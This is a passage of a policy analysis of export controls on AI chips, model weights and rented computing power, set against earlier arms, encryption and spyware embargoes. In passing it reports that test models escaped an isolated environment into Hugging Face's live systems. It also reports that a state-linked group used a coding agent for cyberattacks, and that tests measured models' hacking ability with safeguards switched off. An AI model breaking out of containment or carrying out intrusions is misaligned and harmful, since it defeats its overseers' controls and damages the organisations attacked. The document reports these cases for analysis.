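A slow reply is harder to interpret. Ordinary network delays vary, so the checker has to allow some extra time, and a smuggler can use that time to relay the signal to a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman and colleagues give the distance that a relay could hide:

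*hidden distance = speed of light in fibre × extra time allowed ÷ 2*

Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each extra millisecond allowed for a signal's round trip adds about 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. Hong Kong is roughly 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so if the checker has to allow 25 milliseconds or more, a chip in Hong Kong could pass as one in Malaysia. In the researchers' simulations, delays on ordinary 5G mobile networks varied by about 39 milliseconds, which is far too much to tell the two places apart. A special low-delay service cut this to 2.6 milliseconds, or about 260 kilometres. But their design needs a radio inside the chip's package, so it would not help with chips already in use, and they have tested it only in simulation.

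Pings also reveal little about chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because those chips are switched off. But the lack of a response would still be useful, since a buyer whose first thousand servers did not respond would have trouble explaining why it needed a thousand more. Large smuggling schemes depend on repeat orders, so even a check that detects diversion weeks late could limit the damage.

Researchers disagree about mail-in checks, in which the checker asks an owner at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip. Avellar and Grunewald rate the idea highly, but CSET's researchers think it is not secure enough. Both groups regard video inspections as easier to fake than visits. Devices that would measure what a chip is computing are further off. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and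 another four years to become widespread.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that tracking is infeasible on a large scale and would reveal little, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a Chinese one. The claim about feasibility is too strong if CSET's analysis of pings is right. The claim about who uses the chips is correct, but it applies to renting chips abroad, not to smuggling them. A location check can help enforce a ban on moving chips to China even if it doesn't show who uses the chips that remain elsewhere.

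### How chips compare with the embargoes that held

An embargo is stronger when there are few suppliers, and AI chips meet that condition better than almost any weapon, because a handful of companies supply nearly all of the best ones. Every smuggled B200 came from Nvidia recently, so investigators have a place to start, and each chip could in principle be tracked from the factory.

Having few chip makers is less of an advantage once the chips leave Nvidia's direct customers, because the makers may not know who the final buyers are.

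A data centre full of AI servers needs so much power that a false buyer should stand out, but the servers themselves fit on ordinary cargo flights, so their bulk is only a limited obstacle to smuggling. Unlike ammunition, chips are not used up, and a smuggled server can run for years. It does fall behind as newer chips appear, which is probably why Chinese buyers have kept paying smugglers for the latest models.

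Transit states are cooperating more, with prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan and seizures in Malaysia. Their cooperation remains fragile because most of the pressure comes from Washington and because they want to build data centres. They resemble Jordan in the 1990s more than Liberia, because they have let forbidden goods through but have good reason to maintain friendly relations with the United States.

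Verification at the destination is the clearest weakness. Unlike the UN inspectors in Iraq, American officials in Southeast Asia can inspect only what a buyer shows them. These officials can do almost nothing once the servers are in China. Outsiders do not control China's money either, and Washington has not threatened banks over AI chips as it did over electronics shipped to Russia.

Penalties are the condition most likely to change soon. American prosecutors have charged brokers and executives within months or a few years of the alleged shipments, much faster than courts tried the men who armed Liberia. But convicting a few individuals leaves the trade profitable. The Super Micro indictment describes $2.5 billion of sales, and so far only the broker has admitted guilt.

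## Can the export of model weights be controlled, given what happened with encryption and spyware?

Export controls could probably keep the weights of the best closed models from most foreign buyers, because only a few companies hold them and those companies already want to guard them. Controls can do almost nothing about weights that have already been published or stolen. The United States issued a control on weights in January 2025 but never enforced it, so the closest evidence comes from two earlier attempts to control software. Encryption controls weakened most American encryption products sold abroad for much of the 1990s, before the government largely dropped them. Licensing did not stop the spyware trade, though it later helped governments punish some of the companies.

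### Encryption

Until 1996, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so sending it abroad required the State Department's permission. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting emails and files. Other people posted it on the internet, and it soon spread overseas. Federal investigators examined for about three years whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him.

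The export rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook but refused a licence for a floppy disk containing the code printed in it. Three years later, volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of PGP's source code, which were legal to export, and rebuilt the program from them.

The government also had setbacks in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed that its source code was protected speech. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but according to Lawfare, the government settled first and let Bernstein post his code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

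The controls worked much better on large companies, which had sales to lose. For most of the 1990s, these companies could easily export encryption products only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits. Netscape, for example, made a browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers, and in early 1997 a student at Berkeley found one in three and a half hours.

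In January 2000 the US government let companies export strong encryption to most customers after a technical review. Lewis, in *H200*, calls the controls a failure because foreign software companies were displacing American ones until the restrictions ended. But he adds that American companies then overtook their foreign rivals, which suggests the commercial damage was mostly temporary.

The controls delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which presumably helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages, though no public measure exists of how much. Anyone abroad with a serious secret could already use PGP, so the controls probably had the least effect on the people the government worried about most. The controls also left a security problem at home. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted weak export-era keys, which attackers could exploit.

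### Spyware

Commercial spyware lets a government take over someone's phone or computer and read the messages on it. In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added systems used to create, deliver and operate "intrusion software" to their control list. This required sellers to get a licence but did not ban sales. EU countries applied the listing from the end of 2014. American controls took effect only in 2022, because security researchers had protested that an early draft would also restrict the tools they use to find and report flaws.

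Some governments readily approved spyware sales. Italy gave Hacking Team, a company in Milan, a general export licence in 2015. That July a hacker published the company's internal files, which showed that its customers had included Sudan and Ethiopia. UN investigators had asked whether the Sudanese sale broke an arms embargo, and the company had said that its software was not a weapon. Italy withdrew the general licence in 2016. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and political opponents.

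Other companies used subsidiaries or moved to another country. German prosecutors allege that managers of FinFisher, based in Munich, sold spyware to Turkey without a licence and disguised the deal through a company in Bulgaria. Intellexa, which sells the spyware Predator, worked through companies in several European countries, and its founder moved operations from Cyprus to Greece after the Cypriot police began investigating him. Greece then licensed a sale of Predator to Madagascar.

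The controls did give governments a way to act against particular companies. FinFisher became insolvent in 2022 after prosecutors searched its offices, and prosecutors charged four former managers the next year. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, and Israel reportedly limited its companies' sales of such tools to 37 countries, down from 102. NSO nearly defaulted on its debts but survived, and American investors bought it in 2025. The United States imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa in 2024, and researchers saw its network of servers shrink and then grow again.

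Spyware companies are easier to pressure than the people who spread PGP because spyware needs constant support, while PGP kept working without any help from its creator, Phil Zimmermann. Phone makers keep fixing the flaws that spyware exploits, so customers depend on the seller to find new ones.

### Why one leak is enough

A smuggled rifle arms one fighter, but a single stolen copy of a model can supply any number of users. This makes the leak rate a poor measure for weights, because the target has either none of the model or all of it. What matters is the chance of at least one leak:

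*chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − yearly risk per holder)^(holders × years)*

If ten arms depots each have a 3% chance of losing their whole stock in a year, on average 3% of the weapons will go missing. If ten data centres hold copies of the same weights and each runs the same risk, there is a 26% chance that the entire model escapes within a year and a 60% chance within three. With only three holders, the chance over three years falls to 24%. These figures assume the risks are independent, which they may not be, but they show how much the risk depends on the number of copies.

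No one can recall a file once it has leaked. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency. The next month, an attack that the United States attributes to North Korea used one of them to disrupt British hospitals. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, which protected computers that had installed it. There is no equivalent patch for stolen weights, although defenders can fix some of the weaknesses a stolen model might find.

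### What makes frontier weights easier to control

One programmer could write the encryption program PGP, and it ran on a home computer. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so few organisations can do it and the government knows who they are. These developers also have a strong reason to protect the weights, because a stolen copy could compete with their own service. Arms makers and Nvidia have much less reason to prevent diversion of their products.

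Running a stolen model also takes expensive hardware, but a state or large company could afford enough to run one copy. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte to one byte per parameter, its weights take up 1.4 to 2.8 terabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes at least 10 to 20 of them, which would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 at $30,000 each. A small criminal group might struggle to pay that. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, so chip controls could limit what a thief gains.

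Weights also lose value quickly. Developers replace their leading models within months, whereas a well-designed encryption program can stay useful for decades. A control that keeps weights safe for a year may therefore provide most of the benefit it can. Weights do not contain everything needed to train a successor, so a thief who wants to keep up has to steal again or learn to build models independently.

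Having few holders is less of an advantage as developers put copies of the weights in more countries. Winter-Levy cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 as evidence that host governments might steal the weights. A host government could also seize the building where they are stored.

### Category 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025). Operations used for later fine-tuning counted towards that total, but those used to collect and sort the training data did not. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the category excluded models whose weights were freely available.

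AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archive copy of the rule, shows how widely it would have reached. It covered weights made abroad with controlled American chips, including later versions that someone else had fine-tuned. Companies from the United States and a list of close allies could move weights under an exception if they stored them securely. The result depended heavily on who would hold the copy:

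| What an American developer wanted to do | Licence required under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Store the weights in a secure data centre run by a Japanese company in Japan | No |
| Store them in its own secure data centre in India | No |
| Give them to an Indian company | Yes |
| Publish them for anyone, including people in China | No |

Under the last two rows, a developer could give its model to the whole world but not to one Indian company, which looks absurd. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule tried to control weights and then exempted most of them. That is fair if one counts models, but developers do not usually publish weights that they hope to sell access to. The rule would still have applied to the most commercially valuable models, which were the ones it was written for.

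Its security requirements were probably more useful than its licences. Companies had to keep weights on machines that no other organisation used, vet staff with access to the data centre and have outside assessors certify their security each year. They also had to limit how quickly data could leave. Any connection fast enough to transfer the weights out within six months had to be a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte model, that threshold is about one megabit a second, much slower than ordinary home broadband.

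The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was less reliable. The rule allowed it to be adjusted, but it measured the computation used in training rather than what the model could do. If better methods cut the operations needed by two-thirds, a developer could match a controlled model with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations and need no licence. American export limits on computer speeds in the 1990s had the opposite problem, because ordinary computers kept exceeding them.

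In May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, BIS announced that it would not enforce them. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, quotes the Commerce Department calling the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Mondaq's *Reversal of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules*, BIS said the rule would burden companies, stifle innovation and damage relations with countries that faced limits on chips. These objections concern the rule as a whole, and most have more to do with chips than with weights.

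Lawyers soon treated the control on model weights as defunct. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* concluded that 4E091 had "effectively been removed". But GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement that it would not be enforced was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The repeal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), says the change formalises what the department announced in 2025. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, lists the provisions on weights that the repeal removed, including the one on foreign-made models and the definition of "model weights". Gayed welcomes the repeal and says that the rule had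 pushed allied governments towards suppliers outside the United States. If so, the prospect of the rule was enough to push them, because no company ever had to comply with it.

The government remained interested in controlling models after the repeal. In June 2026 it used export controls to require Anthropic, an American developer, to get licences before giving foreigners its two most advanced models (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). But no general rule now specifies which weights need a licence or how developers should store copies abroad.

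### Leaks, thefts and laboratory security

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its new language model, to researchers who applied and accepted its terms. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download, in what became the best-known leak of model weights. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept spreading. The arrangement had the same flaw as an end-user certificate, because Meta relied on the promises of people it could not supervise.

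Business customers can leak weights too. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In October 2022 intruders broke into another company, NovelAI, and took an image-generating model, copies of which soon circulated publicly.

None of these was the most capable closed model of its day, and all three became known because someone published the files. A government that stole a leading model would have good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of similar public cases is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. States and their companies want the technology. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China, although these did not include model weights.

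Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The highest was meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. They judged that no developer could reach it at the time, and that doing so would take years and require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminals and most other attackers, but did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted it.

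Security has probably improved since then, but so have the attackers' tools. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British government tests in which, over 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and the testers noted that AI attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

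Developers have also misjudged how well they had isolated their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several models in a test environment it believed was sealed off had gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. This was not a theft of weights, but a developer that can't be sure what is getting out of a test environment has reason not to be too confident that it could stop an intelligence agency from stealing them.

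### How much open-weight models leave to protect

Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody needs to steal them. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and were some months behind the best closed ones. Woodward and Rogoyski name Moonshot AI and Alibaba among the Chinese companies that have taken the lead from American developers such as Meta.

The gap depends on the task. In July 2026 British and American government testers compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3 with those of leading closed models. Their results, as Woodward and Rogoyski report them, were:

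| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws, out of 41, that the model could use to run any code it chose | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was therefore far behind on the hardest task, but it could sometimes complete an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would not have had the same results. Someone who stole the weights might get them, because many of those safeguards run outside the model. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to what theft would add in this field, although newer closed models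 have appeared since July.

A control on weights protects only the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones. If open-weight models match a closed model six months after its release, someone who steals the weights after one month gains a five-month advantage over everyone using open models, while someone who steals them after five months gains only one month. If open-weight developers catch up faster, the control is worth less even if no one steals the weights. A few months could matter a good deal to a government searching for flaws in another country's power grid, but hardly at all to a company that wants a chatbot.

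Just Security argues that, because of open-weight releases and worldwide sharing, export controls can delay the spread of AI but not determine who leads in it. The evidence about weights seems to support this. Delay can still be worthwhile when a model is dangerous and defenders need time to prepare, but it would be a poor reason to restrict models that are no better than those anyone can download.

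The United States could try to limit what people can download by restricting American open-weight releases. Winter-Levy described bipartisan bills to do this in 2024, while Meta and several investors opposed any control on weights. American regulations already exclude widely available software, according to Harvard Law Review. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that in August 2026 officials were considering whether to add open-weight models, which were then exempt, to a voluntary programme of government tests before release.

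A compulsory limit on publication would revive the legal fight over encryption. EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, argues that free expression requires public access to the best AI. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) expects courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. One reason for the distinction is that programmers can read source code, but nobody can read trillions of learned numbers as a statement of ideas. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) treats the question as open and recommends designing any licensing system as if free-speech protections apply. The issue matters less for closed weights, because a developer that sends a confidential file to one foreign customer isn't trying to publish it.

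Even if a U.S. limit on releasing model weights survived in court, it would not bind Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Alibaba. It would remove American models from the open market and leave users abroad with Chinese ones, much as foreign companies gained customers during the encryption controls.

### Weights and the conditions that made embargoes hold

Closed and published weights differ so much that they need separate judgements:

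| Condition | Closed frontier weights | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Yes | No: anyone with a copy can supply more |
| Suppliers agree | American developers mostly want secrecy; China is outside any agreement | No |
| Transit states cooperate | Matters where developers store copies abroad | Irrelevant: the file crosses borders over the internet |
| Bulky goods, or goods that need service | Easy to move, but soon outdated | Easy to move; newer versions often follow |
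| Checks at the destination | Possible at approved data centres, not after a theft | No |
| Outsiders control the target's money | No | Irrelevant: the weights are free |
| Helpers pay a price | Possible for employees and companies, harder for states | No, if publication is legal |
| No quick substitute | Only for abilities that open models lack | Others can quickly replace a withdrawn model |

Closed weights do best on the first condition, which they meet better than most weapons do. They do worst on checking, because a developer may never learn that someone has copied the weights, whereas the UN inspectors in Iraq could at least look for missing equipment.

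Cooperation abroad would help protect authorised copies, because a data-centre operator in Malaysia, for example, has a reason to protect American models if it wants to keep hosting them. But foreign customs services cannot help with theft over a network.

Penalties might deter an employee or a cloud company. The spyware cases suggest penalties work best on businesses with offices, debts and customers in countries that enforce the rules. An intelligence agency isn't exposed in these ways, and it is also the thief most likely to get past a developer's security.

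The lack of agreement among suppliers is the hardest problem to fix. CoCom targeted the Soviet bloc, which had little technology to offer other buyers. China is the main target of the American controls and also the leading supplier of open-weight models, so it can undermine a ban on exporting weights by publishing its own models' weights.

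## Can a country be denied AI services and rented computing power?

The United States could probably deny Chinese companies most of the computing power they rent abroad, because renting on that scale takes large data centres that are hard to hide. It is much less likely to keep them from using finished AI models, which people can reach through an account in someone else's name. In both cases the supplier can stop the service at any moment, whereas an arms exporter cannot stop a gun from working after delivery, but it is hard to know who the customer is. American AI companies have barred Chinese users from their models for years, but the government began to restrict rented chips only in November 2026, too recently to show results.

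### Renting chips and using a finished model

A company that rents chips brings its own data and software, and can train a model in a Malaysian data centre, copy the weights home and close the account. If it uses a finished model instead, such as Anthropic's Claude, it sends questions or tasks over the internet and gets back only the answers.

Arms embargoes cover services too. Most UN embargoes forbid technical help and training, and Vorrath notes that those on Libya, South Sudan and the Central African Republic also ban armed mercenaries. Selling access to a finished model is a little like supplying mercenaries, because the customer loses the skills when the service ends. Renting out chips to train a model is closer to running a military training course, because closing the customer's account prevents further training runs but leaves it with the models it has already trained.

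Suppliers of the two services also know different things about their customers. A data-centre operator knows who pays and how many chips they use. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies generally say they don't monitor what customers run, though they have the technical means to do so. The developer of a finished model can read the requests customers send it.

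That visibility helped Anthropic in September 2025, when it detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the agent did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so its ban had failed to keep the group out. But it could see the attacks and close the accounts, which would have been impossible if the group had been running a stolen copy of the model.

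### Chinese companies in foreign data centres

Chinese companies have rented chips that they could not legally import. Tan cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train models for finance and science. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200 chips from a Japanese provider for $1.2 billion. Customers often reserve chips for five to seven years.

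A rental the size of INF Tech's, 2,300 chips, can produce a serious model, though not the best one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which are less than half as fast as Blackwell chips. Tan considers INF Tech's chips enough to adapt leading models but far too few to train new ones, which is fair for the very largest models.

The think tank IFP estimates that China could have remote access to about a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Epoch AI's central estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, so China may now get more computing power from renting than from smuggling. The US government has published no figure. ChinaTalk argues that officials cannot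 know how China uses rented chips unless they require providers to identify their customers.

These arrangements were legal because only data crossed a border. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a similar view of software on American servers: foreigners could use it remotely without this counting as an export, as long as they could not download it. BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip licences, but for years it generally chose not to. Even in May 2026, when it confirmed that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a licence to buy advanced chips, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

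### The remote-access rule, step by step

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppose an operator in Malaysia wants 1,000 H100s and plans to rent them to a Chinese company. Based on Morrison Foerster's account of the rule, the test works like this:

1. *Knowledge.* The rule controls the supply of the chips, not the rental contract. Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers them needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable.
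2. *Headquarters.* The customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the office that signs the contract may be. The same applies to Macau and to the other countries under a US arms embargo.
3. *Quantity.* The licence requirement applies if these customers get more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance.
4. *Linked data centres.* Operators must add up the computing power at sites that share resources and balance work between them as a unified whole.
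5. *Later changes.* If the operator first rents the chips to a Malaysian bank and later moves them to a Chinese customer, the control can apply then, even to someone who took no part in the original sale.

Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions", a serious threat to any operator that plans to keep buying Nvidia's chips. Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains contestable claims about whether some earlier rentals were legal, so operators may have to worry about those too.

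American cloud companies are exempt from the separate licences for chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries if they report their shipments, but the remote-access control applies to them worldwide. These companies include Oracle, whose largest customer is ByteDance, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### What 12,000,000 units means

Total processing performance is a measure of a chip's theoretical speed, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic:

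*total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used*

The calculation uses whichever number format gives the highest result and excludes any speed gained by skipping zeros. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* gives 4,800 as the score at which a data-centre chip automatically falls under the strictest controls.

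An H100 scores 15,832 and the limit is 12,000,000, so a data centre could rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence. A B200 scores about 36,000, so 334 of them would reach the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would total about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 about 45 times.

The threshold still leaves room for useful work, because it constrains very large training runs much more than smaller projects. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 757 H100s could supply in roughly five months. But a run of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the repealed AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take the same chips more than five years, even if they ran at 40% of their top speed throughout.

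### Where the rule could leak

A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Tan warns that customers may spread a training run over several clusters to hide its size. Splitting up the training of a single large model is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and sites connected closely enough to do that may count as linked. It is much easier to split up work that consists of separate tasks, such as answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

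But splitting could not preserve the whole trade. If Chinese companies rented a million H100-equivalents in lots of 757, they would need more than 1,300 separate data centres or unlinked groups of them. Some operators may reorganise legally, since Morrison Foerster advises those with several sites to consider whether to separate Chinese customers' computing power from the rest.

A shell company is probably the greater danger. A new firm in Singapore with a local director could rent the chips for an undisclosed Chinese client. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company, so this would be illegal if the supplier knew. Data centres and exporters must now check both direct and indirect ownership, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Those checks rely largely on company documents, as arms exporters relied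 on end-user certificates. But a rental lasts for years, so an operator that misses a false customer at first can still catch it later.

A real change of headquarters is harder to deal with. Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved to Singapore in 2025. Other start-ups could do the same to keep their access to chips, and officials would have to decide whether such a company was still Chinese.

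The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. These systems can run on the same chips as language models. An operator that doesn't look at its customers' work has little way of knowing whether a customer that rented a cluster for recommendations has started training something else on it.

Data centres inside the United States are another gap. Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. He thinks Chinese companies probably rent some computing power in America already, though they may have preferred other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. The Remote Access Security Act, which had passed the House of Representatives by May 2026, would give BIS authority over rentals both in the United States and abroad.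 Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

Politics may weaken the rule more than any of these gaps. BIS can grant licences generously or sparingly, and American policy has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that in January 2026 the government reopened sales of the H200 to China while Congress was growing more interested in restricting remote access. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule. BIS released it as President Trump left to meet Xi Jinping. *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (Reuters, in The Straits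 Times, 2026) says that Trump often makes such moves before meetings with Beijing, so he might trade this one away.

### Bans by the AI companies

Access to finished models has depended mostly on company policy. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking requests to its API from China, but Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible business customers there through its own cloud service. In September 2025 Anthropic also began refusing any company more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported country, wherever that company operates.

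A developer can change such a policy at any time, and its competitors don't have to adopt the same one. The bans also don't fully explain why most people in China use other chatbots, because the Chinese government itself blocks ChatGPT and requires public AI services to register.

Resellers get round the bans by buying access in a permitted country and passing it on, often through large pools of accounts. The developer sees a customer in the permitted country and may never learn who is asking the questions. It can close a suspicious account, but the effect depends on how quickly the reseller replaces it:

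*share of time with access = average life of an account ÷ (average life + time to replace it)*

If accounts last 30 days and take two days to replace, a customer with one account has access 94% of the time. If the developer finds accounts within three days, access falls to 60%. But a reseller with five such accounts, each failing independently, would have at least one working 99% of the time. Developers therefore need to find whole networks of accounts, not just close them one by one. Stricter identity checks would help but would also burden honest users.

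Even an imperfect ban can deny a company service reliable enough for a large business. A bank or carmaker is unlikely to build its customer service on accounts that could be shut down the next day, but a hacker or researcher who needs a few thousand answers can put up with the interruptions.

### Distillation

Rival developers may want a strong model's answers for distillation, which means collecting its responses to many prompts and training their own model to produce similar ones. They never see the original's weights, and the copy is usually weaker, but they can save much of the work of finding out how to teach a skill. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

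In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many legitimate programmers would exceed, so request counts alone would not have identified most of these accounts. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts instead. It also said that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day of its release. If so, distillers need continuing access to keep up with new models, which gives the model's developer more chances to detect them.

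The cost is too low to be a deterrent. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text) at $15 per million tokens, all 16 million exchanges would cost about $480,000, the price of roughly 16 AI chips at $30,000 each.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. The technique is standard, but their defence does not address the complaint about false accounts and broken terms of service.

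It is less clear how much distillation has helped. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more likely, since distillation still requires skilled engineers, a good base model and plenty of chips. The remote-access rule could therefore limit how Chinese companies use the answers they collect, even if nobody can stop them from collecting those answers.

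### The order of June 2026

The US government's most drastic attempt to control a finished model affected far more people than its likely targets. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed licences to provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner, even those living in the United States, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski link the order to concern about the models' hacking ability. Anthropic had reported that an early version of its most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

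Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. The company restored the models 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

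The order withdrew a product from all its users in a few days, which no arms embargo has ever done. That showed remarkable control over supply, but the order was also extremely imprecise, because it cut off American hospitals and British banks along with any hostile hackers. Better identity checks would make a future order narrower, but they would not settle how a company should treat a French firm with Chinese shareholders or a Chinese engineer at an American firm.

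### The case against cutting off services

The suppliers lose money. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ownership ban would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Data-centre operators may lose more, because some have contracts with Chinese customers that run for years beyond the February deadline. While chips are scarce, they can probably find new tenants, but perhaps not on the same terms. Tan adds that the expense of checking customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips.

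That risk looks modest for now. Tan acknowledges that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so a Malaysian operator that gave up Nvidia would have trouble filling its racks. The risk will grow if Chinese chip production does, and Southeast Asia's market for shared data-centre space is expanding much faster than the rest of the world's.

Buyers of finished models can already turn to other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that after the June order, governments without leading developers of their own should negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so an order meant to protect American security could send American allies to Chinese developers, even if those developers' models are somewhat worse.

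Defenders also need the models. A power company that uses one to find flaws in its own software loses that protection when the service stops, while an attacker with an open-weight model can keep using it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the danger to dependent countries as more a future problem than a present one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. Their argument is a reason not to cut off allies without notice, as happened in June, but a much weaker reason not to refuse service to a known hacking group.

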